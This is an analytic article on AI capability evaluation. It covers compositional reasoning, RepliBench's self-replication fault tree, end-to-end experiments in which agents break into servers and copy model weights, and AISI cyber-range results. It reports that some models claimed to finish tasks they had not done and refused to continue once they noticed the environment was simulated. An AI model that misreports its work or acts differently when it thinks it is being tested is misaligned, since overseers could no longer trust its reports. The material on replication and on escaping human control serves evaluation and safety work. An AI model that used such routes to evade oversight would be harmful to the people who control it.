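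GPT-5.6 Sol came last overall, behind three "Flash" models. Developers usually give that name to their cheaper and faster versions, so the scaffold or settings may not have suited GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents also gave up early. In the largest tasks, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and had more than half of their allowed tool calls left. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether telling these agents to continue would have helped, but that is one of the first things a determined user would try.

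## How written reasoning and training restore the missing combination

Written reasoning helps because it turns the bridge entity into text the model can read. To complete the phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first write "John Lennon". Those words then enter at the first layer, like the prompt, and the model can use all its layers to look up Lennon's wife.

Writing out Lennon's name removes both obstacles that Biran and Balesni proposed. The second lookup no longer comes too late, and the name now appears as a word in a text, which is the form in which the model learned facts about him.

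When a model writes out its reasoning, a six-hop question becomes six one-hop questions, none of which needs more depth than a single lookup. This fits the large gains from written reasoning on SOCRATES and in *Composition Collapse*.

The model still has to choose the right steps, though. Llama miscounted the fitness coach's medals even though it could write out its reasoning.

### Storing results and splitting the work

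On a long task, the written record can become a problem. A typical scaffold adds every command and result to one growing text and gives the model all of it at each turn. After a hundred turns, the model may be reading a kind of text it never saw in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested a scaffold that avoids this, called a Recursive Language Model. It keeps the material outside the model, which handles it by writing code. The code can split the material into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model with a short question, and store the answers, so that each copy sees only a small, familiar task.

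The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. The model practised on short versions of six tasks and was then tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive scaffold, its scores on the long versions closely followed its scores on the short ones. Without a scaffold, the model often scored higher on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. This comparison was partly unequal because some of the long texts exceeded what the model can normally read at once.

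Comparing scaffolds is more informative. One scaffold let the model write code but not call copies of itself. With it, the model did well when a program alone could solve the task, such as following links in a network, but struggled when it had to read and judge many pieces of text. Another let the model call copies of itself, but not from code. There, the model learned habits such as writing out long lists by hand, which broke down on longer texts. The advantage of calling copies from code therefore came from splitting the work in a way that stays the same as the task grows.

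These tasks are unusually easy to split because the model can often label one text without knowing the label of the next. Attacks on a computer network are harder to split in advance because each step depends on the results of the previous one.

### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function from worked examples. It then practised applying two functions in a row, with no worked solutions and a reward only for the correct final string. The test used functions the model had never combined during this practice.

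The model solved 64% of the new two-function problems. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from about 1% to 15% on four, although it had never practised on more than two. Practice on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left accuracy on three-function problems near zero. Supervised training, in which the model imitated its own correct answers to the two-function problems, produced only 15% accuracy on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three.

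Karmim and Wang found that small models that answer immediately can rarely combine facts they have never seen in any combination. Yuan's model could do this with functions, probably because it wrote out its reasoning and so didn't need a second copy of each function in its upper layers.

The model's mistakes fit this explanation. Before the practice, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After the practice, it no longer ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. If the model handled every function equally well, its 64% accuracy on two-function problems would imply 80% on each function and 51% on three-function problems, but it achieved only 30% on the latter. Some functions make the string longer,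 which may make the later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained with reinforcement learning to one without this practice, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. On one- and two-function problems, its lead shrank as k grew. Trained models often show this shrinking lead, and some researchers cite it to argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find by retrying. On the five-function problems, an evaluator who relied on retries would have missed much of what a round of training could add.

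The practice even carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after reinforcement learning on the string problems alone. A model with the same string practice but no Countdown basics failed completely.

### What the separate skills have to include

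In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions that combine facts from memory with facts from the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who that person's business partner is and what the partner does. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate about 181,000 worked solutions to such questions, all about invented people. The model then scored 90% on questions about new people that followed a familiar path, such as from editor to business partner to occupation.

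The paper contrasts this with a score of 18% on "novel facts and reasoning paths", which covers only questions with a relation, such as "advisor", that appeared in no training question. When the relations were familiar and only their sequence was new, the model scored 76%, so it had learned to recombine them fairly well. The 18% is not clearly a composition failure, because the components were probably missing too. A model trained only on questions answered from memory scored under 4% on such questions when they involved a new relation.

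Reinforcement learning helped with new relations, but how much it helped depended on the model's earlier training. The researchers taught one model to answer some questions from memory alone and others from the prompt alone. It scored between 24% and 35% on the mixed questions, depending on how familiar their paths were. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled its scores at every level of familiarity. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less. So did models that had already trained on some mixed examples, even though their scores before reinforcement learning were similar.

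Once the model had both skills, training on just 50 mixed questions produced a clear improvement, with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. But each skill already involved combining facts, since both the questions from memory and those from the prompt required chains of two to five facts. The model therefore knew how to follow a chain and mainly had to learn to switch between sources partway through.

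In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics. They joined existing problems so that the answer to one determined a number in the next, much as Hosseini and colleagues had done for testing. They wanted to get more training out of a limited supply of problems. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters soon solved about three quarters of its practice problems on every attempt, and a model learns nothing more from such problems. Joining them makes them hard enough to be useful again. The table gives accuracy on chains of three problems.

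| Parameters (billions) | Without Composition-RL | With Composition-RL | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

Better combining may not explain all of these gains, because the training also made the models better at mathematics in general. On one set of single competition problems, the smallest model's score rose from 23% to 31%. A rise in its accuracy on each problem in a chain from 74% to 89% would alone have raised its score on chains of three from 40% to 69%. A baseline like the one Hosseini and colleagues calculated would separate the effect of better combining from that of better general mathematics.

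*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on single-step tasks with training on combined tasks. The tasks involve data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-step task, the model makes one change, such as inserting the number 4 at position 2 of a list. In a combined task, it makes a series of changes, each to the result of the one before.

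Reinforcement learning on single steps improved performance on those steps, but it gave only marginal gains on a series of insertions and almost none when the series mixed insertions with deletions. Training on whole series improved performance on both kinds of series. The result for mixed series held for models from three families. He et al. explain this partly by noting that practice on single steps doesn't expose a model to the states that a long series of changes produces.

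*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they couldn't solve problems that required both. Training on separate skills evidently isn't enough to teach models to combine them, which is consistent with the poor results of Yuan's model after training on single functions.

### Does a model need to see combined examples first?

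Yuan's model learned to combine functions without imitating any combined solutions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning couldn't achieve this in their experiment. They taught two versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic in a number system with 11 scrambled symbols. One version also imitated solutions to two-part problems, in which the answer to the first part goes into the second. They then used reinforcement learning to train both versions on problems with three to five parts.

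The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, although it had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create one, and they acknowledge the tension with Yuan's results.

The two experiments began reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Yuan's model started on two-function problems, some of which it could already solve if it tried often enough. Krishnamurthy's started on three to five parts. This matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, put this condition in mathematical form. Suppose a model takes a useful step, such as carrying the first answer into the second part, in a fraction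 p of its attempts. Let Δ be how much more often attempts with this step succeed than attempts without it, and let R be the overall success rate. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by

p(1 − p)Δ ÷ R

If the model never takes the step, p is zero, and rewarding success can't make the step more common.

Very rare successes are almost as unhelpful as none. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 practice problems, with eight attempts at each. In one pass through the set, a model that succeeded on 1% of its attempts would solve about 79 problems at least once, while one that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would probably solve one at most. There are only 11 symbols, so a random guess is also right about 9% of the time, and rewarding lucky guesses teaches a model nothing about combining.

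*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with another set of string functions. Reinforcement learning that started directly on four-function problems left accuracy below 3%. Supervised training on combined examples raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

| Experiment | Combined solutions seen first | Reinforcement learning on | Result |
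|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two functions | Gains on two functions and on longer problems |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | None | Four functions | Below 3% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Yes | Four functions | About 50% |

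The results are therefore compatible. A model seems to need a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds, and either worked examples or easier problems can provide one. The most direct test would be to train Krishnamurthy's unprepared model on two-part problems first. The models also differed. Yuan's model, Llama 3.1, had surely been trained on a lot of computer code, where one function often takes another's output, so it may not have learned to combine functions from rewards alone.

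Researchers disagree over whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the longest combinations it has seen. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that it could not in their programming tasks, where the ability to combine came entirely from supervised training. A handful of examples that no shortcut could solve was enough, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect.

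Yuan and Krishnamurthy both found that reinforcement learning enabled models to go from two-part combinations to longer ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also reports that the trained model succeeded on new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Reinforcement learning can evidently help models combine more parts on some tasks, but it isn't yet clear which tasks.

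### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Sometimes a model can already combine two things but doesn't when asked in the usual way. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, observed this in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, but others never did.

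The researchers then strengthened the request in two ways, either adding the internal signal for "blue" directly to the model's representations or exaggerating the colour values in the prompt. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked before then, so they probably revealed an ability the model already had.

Later training seems to have connected the prompt to this ability. Park and colleagues put the part of a finished model that processes the prompt into earlier versions of the same model. Versions from about the point in training when the stronger requests began to work onward could then draw small blue circles. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a model did not learn to draw a woman in a hat when asked normally, even after two million training steps, but it did so when the researchers intervened on its representations.

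These were small image models, and the researchers knew exactly which signal to strengthen. Finding the equivalent signal for a multi-step attack in a large language model would be much harder. Still, the experiments show that a model can fail at a new combination under every ordinary prompt and yet be able to produce it, even when it isn't hiding the ability on purpose. They also suggest that a little training can sometimes have a large effect because it may only have to connect the request to an ability the model already has.

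### Sorting failures by what removes them

An evaluator can use these findings to sort composition failures by adding help in two stages:

1. **Written steps.** The model may reason at length, and a scaffold stores its results and lets it split the work. Failures that disappear at this stage came from a lack of working space.
2. **A little training.** The model trains on a small number of combined tasks that are not in the test. Failures that disappear now came from a missing habit of combining, or from an ability that ordinary prompts didn't reach.

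Failures that remain after both stages form the third group. For most safety questions, an evaluator should treat the first group as tasks the model can do, because ordinary users can let a model write out its reasoning and can often give it a scaffold. The exception is a test of what a model can do without visible reasoning. The second group matters most if outsiders can train the model, as they always can once a developer has released its weights.

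An evaluator can misclassify a model by training it the wrong way. Using only reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts would have put Krishnamurthy's unprepared model in the third group, although some two-part examples would have moved it to the second. The training should therefore start with short combinations and include a few worked solutions that no shortcut could produce. It should also use different facts or skills from the test, and the evaluator should measure the parts again afterwards. Otherwise, the training may have taught the model the parts or the answers.

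The transfer from string functions to Countdown suggests that evaluators testing for dangerous tasks could train the model on harmless combinations with a similar structure. But that transfer was between two artificial tasks, so failure after such training would be weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

"A little" training has no natural cutoff. Cheng's model improved with 50 mixed questions, while the largest Composition-RL training set had about 199,000 problems. An evaluator should report the amount of training along with the result, because a failure is much less reassuring if 50 examples can remove it than if removing it takes 100,000.

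Some failures have persisted after a good deal of training. In one task from He and colleagues, the model has to work along several branches and then merge the results. Their models handled the single steps almost perfectly, and training on the whole task helped, but accuracy still fell sharply as the problems grew. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle new arrangements of operations but remained weak on some lopsided ones. Both results come from particular training methods, and the main model in the study by He and colleagues had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger model or a different method might still succeed.

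For failures in this third group, the evaluator should look at what kind of mistake remains. If the model follows the right plan but gets single steps wrong, as Yuan's did after practice, a scaffold that checks each result may be enough. If it still ignores some steps or connects them wrongly, checking the results won't help, because each one may be correct.

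## What tests of separate parts can prove about the whole

An evaluator can classify a model's failures on a whole task only after running that task, but for many dangerous abilities, the only results are scores on the parts. RepliBench, the self-copying benchmark that the AI Security Institute published in 2025, is a useful case because other researchers have since run much of the same task from start to finish. Their results show where an inference from the parts would have been wrong.

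### How a fault tree turns one ability into 20 tests

Engineers draw a fault tree to work out how an accident could happen. They put the accident at the top and the conditions that would cause it below, then break down each condition the same way until they reach events they can measure. Where the tree branches, either all the conditions below are necessary or any one of them is enough. A fire, for example, needs fuel and a spark, but the spark can come from a motor or a cigarette.

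The AI Security Institute adapted this method to an ability instead of an accident. At the top of its tree is an AI agent that copies itself across the internet and stays out of human control. Below that are four abilities that the agent would need:

- getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that training produced and that a copy needs in order to run
- installing itself on new computers
- acquiring money or computing power
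- keeping its access to those computers and evading human control for long periods

The researchers broke these down further into 20 task families, with 86 tasks in all. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider. In others, it has to copy weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, or fool an identity check like those banks use. The agents work in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

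The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine families for the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did well with cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up lasting copies and to get weights past realistic defences.

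Some models failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. They reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, ignored steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

Scores have risen quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. They were still weaker at installing copies and keeping them running than at acquiring money and computing power.

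The institute treats failure on the separate tasks as evidence that a model probably can't copy itself, provided the institute's account of how replication works is right. Success is less conclusive, because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete several in sequence undetected.

### What happened when researchers ran the whole task

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these steps in one test. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model and the software to run it onto the server, and get the copy to answer a request. Open models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models copied an open Qwen model instead, because users have no access to the weights of Claude or GPT models. The table shows how far three versions of Claude Opus got, excluding runs in which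 the model refused.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights onto it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copied model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 6% | 16% | 81% |

A test of the break-in step alone would have given the three models similar scores, although their success rates on the whole task ranged from 6% to 81%. The step where they most often failed also differed between models. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually copied them but couldn't get the copy to answer.

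These may not be composition failures, because copying and starting a large model could be hard on their own. To find out, the researchers would have had to test those steps separately, giving them to an agent that already controlled the server.

The results for the open model Qwen3.5-122B look more like a failure to combine the parts. Its scaffold had one agent break in and then launch a second agent to do the copying. The first agent took full control of the server in 30 of 47 runs, but the second started work in only 15 of those 30. A list of the skills needed for replication would not include this hand-over, because the step exists only when a scaffold divides the work this way. Qwen3.6-27B, using a different scaffold, managed the hand-over in 27 of 28 runs.

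In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported a similar difficulty in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

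According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GLM-5.2 spread an 8-billion-parameter model to all eight computers on an isolated network in four of five runs, and to seven in the fifth. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

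That objection is fair, since GLM-5.2 was spreading a smaller model rather than itself. It also applies to the Claude results in the table, but not to the open models that Air and colleagues tested. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a server in another country, and the copies did the same until the model was running on three new machines. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Even this end-to-end test of copying covered only part of what RepliBench's fault tree describes, so it is still a component test of living independently on the internet. The servers had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence, and the agents knew the name of each target in advance. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable hardware is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Nobody tested whether the copies could pay for anything or survive an attempt to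 remove them.

Replication results also matter less to developers' release decisions than they once did. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### When failing one part rules out the whole

A model that fails a part can't do the whole task if every way of doing the task requires that part. The identity check in RepliBench doesn't meet this condition. In 2025, the AI Security Institute named the check among the few tasks holding models back. But an agent needs to pass such a check only if it wants to rent computers or open a financial account. The agents that Air and colleagues tested broke into someone else's computer, so nobody asked them for identification. Failing the check was good evidence that a model couldn't replicate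 by renting computers, but it had no bearing on whether the model could replicate by breaking into them.

Smaller steps can turn out to be unnecessary too. Air and colleagues expected an agent to steal a password, log in to the server and then take full control. On their second target, Qwen3.5-122B logged in with stolen credentials in 79% of runs but took full control in 94%, because the server's weakness also let it run commands directly. An evaluator who assumed the login was necessary would have capped the estimated success rate of every later step at 79%.

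Getting a model's weights is a serious obstacle if the developer keeps them secret, but not if the model is open. In some runs, the agents downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website without anyone suggesting it. A person or another AI system can also do a part of the task that a model can't, so the model's failure at that part doesn't rule out the harm.

To show that a model can't do the whole task, an evaluator has to show that it fails at least one part of every route. This requires knowing all the routes, but a fault tree contains only those its designers thought of.

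### How much success on every part leaves open

Suppose that a task has 20 parts, that all of them are necessary, and that nothing else is. If a model succeeds at each part 95% of the time, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The result depends on whether the failures happen in the same runs. If the model fails every part in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% succeed. If each part fails in a different 5% of runs, the failures cover all the runs and the model never completes the task. In general:

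1 − (sum of the parts' failure rates) ≤ chance of completing the whole ≤ success rate of the weakest part

When the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. If failures on different parts are independent, the success rates multiply, as in the formula for long tasks.

| Success on each of 20 parts | Lowest possible for the whole | If failures are independent | Highest possible for the whole |
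|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

Scores on the parts are informative about the whole only when they are very high, and establishing such scores takes many runs. If a model succeeds in ten out of ten runs, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Ten perfect runs on each of 20 parts therefore don't guarantee any success on the whole. Evaluators would need about 300 perfect runs per part, or 6,000 in total, to show 99% reliability on each one.

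The upper limit fails if the model can bypass a part, as Qwen did with the login. The lower limit fails if the list of parts leaves out something necessary, such as the handover between Qwen's two agents. Both limits also require that evaluators measure each part under the same conditions as in the whole task.

Those conditions can make a part harder or easier. Zhao found that the same calculation was less reliable within a longer task. But in the Anthropic study, each copy could leave the next one notes on how it had solved problems. According to 华尔街见闻, this raised the success rate for installing the model from 45% to as much as 84%. A test that started every agent without notes would have missed most of that improvement.

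Evaluators avoid this problem if they run the whole task and calculate each stage's success rate only from the runs that reached it. These rates always multiply to the overall result, while the product of rates from separate tests is only an estimate. Once Opus 4 controlled the server, its rates were 97% for finding the model files, 23% for copying them, 50% for starting the model and 50% for getting an answer. Their product is the 6% in the table. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes another prototype, a computer virus that uses the machines it infects to run the AI that plans its next infections. Its success rates at three stages were about 80%, 53% and 88%, which multiply to about 37%.

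### Why pass@10 scores can't simply be multiplied

RepliBench gives each model ten chances, which makes its scores harder to combine. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A pass@10 of 50% means a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Suppose a task has four parts, each with a pass@10 of 50%. Multiplying the four scores gives about 6%, but this is the success rate of an agent that can try each part up to ten times, can tell when it has succeeded and keeps its progress after a failure. An agent with one attempt at each part would complete the task about once in 50,000 runs. With ten attempts at the whole task, starting over each time, its chance would still be only about 1 in 5,000.

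The 7% is a minimum. If a model always succeeds on half of a benchmark's tasks and always fails on the other half, its average pass@10 and its average success rate per attempt are both 50%. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 came fairly close to this pattern. A pass@10 of 50% can therefore correspond to a success rate anywhere from 7% to 50% per attempt, and readers can't tell where in that range a model falls unless evaluators publish the results of individual attempts.

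A single attempt per task also gives an unreliable score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. They recommend estimating the single-attempt success rate from several runs and treating pass@k as an optimistic bound. That bound may be the right figure for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success, but not for one whose first failure triggers an alarm.

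### Estimating the whole from milestones

In Air and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs, although it logged in to the target server in 45 of them. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in a third of its runs.

Milestone scoring would have given GPT-5 credit for those logins. A version that Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024 also estimates the chance of completing the whole task. They divided each task into ordered milestones and started the agent at each one from a prepared state, as if it had completed the earlier ones. They also measured how much expert help the agent needed.

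*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one of these tests. The test had four milestones, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability that its chance of completing the whole task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. They would have needed about 10,000 runs of the whole task, all of them failures, to reach the same limit.

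Almost all of this saving comes from assuming that the milestone success rates multiply. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if one hidden condition determines whether an agent passes every milestone or none. If the condition is favourable in 10% of runs, multiplying gives a 1% chance of passing two milestones in a row, but the true chance is 10%. If evaluators can assume only that the whole task is no easier than any single milestone, 40 failures show that the success rate is below about 9%, which is no tighter than the bound from 40 failed runs of the whole task.

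The chance of eventual success also depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let p be the success rate at each of k milestones and B the total number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If p is small and success remains unlikely, the chance of finishing is approximately:

- B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning
- (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k! if the agent keeps all its progress

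If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. If failures erase nothing, it needs k successes anywhere among its attempts, which can happen in many more ways. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that evaluators could be confident the Gemini models' chance of success was below 1% for up to 185 attempts in the first case, but only ten in the second. Real attackers will usually keep some progress, since a stolen password still works after a program crashes.

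All these calculations assume that the prepared states resemble those an agent would reach by itself, and that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. A developer relying on such an estimate should therefore also run the whole task where that is safe, even if it expects every run to fail.

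### What an inability argument has to assume

Developers use results like these to support an inability argument within a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In the example from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one.

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, a cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, uses two kinds of reasoning step. Decomposition divides a claim into claims about its parts, for example by replacing "the system adds no unacceptable cyber risk" with a separate claim about each kind of attack. This is valid only if the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, for example by taking a system's failure on a set of hacking exercises to mean that it cannot find weaknesses in a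 power grid's software. This step is valid only if the test represents the real task.

The template reduces the number of attacks to test by starting with the easiest ones. Goemans and colleagues argue that a system that can't help a beginner with a simple attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. But what is easy for people may not be easy for AI. GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, did far better on graduate-level science questions than on KenKen puzzles. A model could likewise fail a beginner's exercise and still do well at part of an expert's attack.

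The developer can't list the parts of new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the system. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights.

They also list reasons the tests might mislead. Abilities can interact, so separate scores don't measure everything a system can do with them together. Developers under commercial pressure might choose tasks their system does badly on. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, but some claims in the template are still assumptions without evidence, including that evaluators have considered every important reason a test might understate a system's ability.

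The template treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. The limits for tasks with many parts would then also apply to the argument. If the argument requires ten claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%.

A short argument that a model lacks one ability every route requires can be stronger than a long argument that covers every part. For self-replication, the obvious such ability is getting a copied model to run on an unfamiliar machine, because there is no working copy without it. Evaluators can no longer make this argument even for some small models. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

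## Cyberattack tests: single challenges and full networks

Cyberattacks are among the few dangerous abilities for which evaluators can test both the parts and something close to the whole.

Evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges to test individual parts of a cyberattack. Each challenge hides a short piece of text, called a flag, in a system with a security weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag, which usually takes one kind of skill. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

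Evaluators test a whole attack in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. The model gets a goal and has to work out the steps itself. Something it discovers on one machine may become useful only much later, on another. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute then built its own ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced AI and poor at imitating monitored networks.

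### Three rounds of range tests in 2026

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It didn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack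 industrial systems.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further along in its development, finished both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

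| Reported in | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
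| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure small improvements. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least the observed margin about one time in five. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is much too large to be due to chance.

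### What the test conditions leave out

The first two ranges were easy targets. Their networks were small and weakly protected, and AISI had deliberately left a route for the models to find. The models started with network access, faced no active defenders, and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

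AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test network with no planted route, so the Astra models had to find a way through that its builders hadn't intended. The designers had considered the likely threats, and the security design had passed a review. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

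However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. Assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why Sol failed where the Astra models succeeded. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

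AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. This makes sense in a test of ability, because a refusal would look like a failure, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

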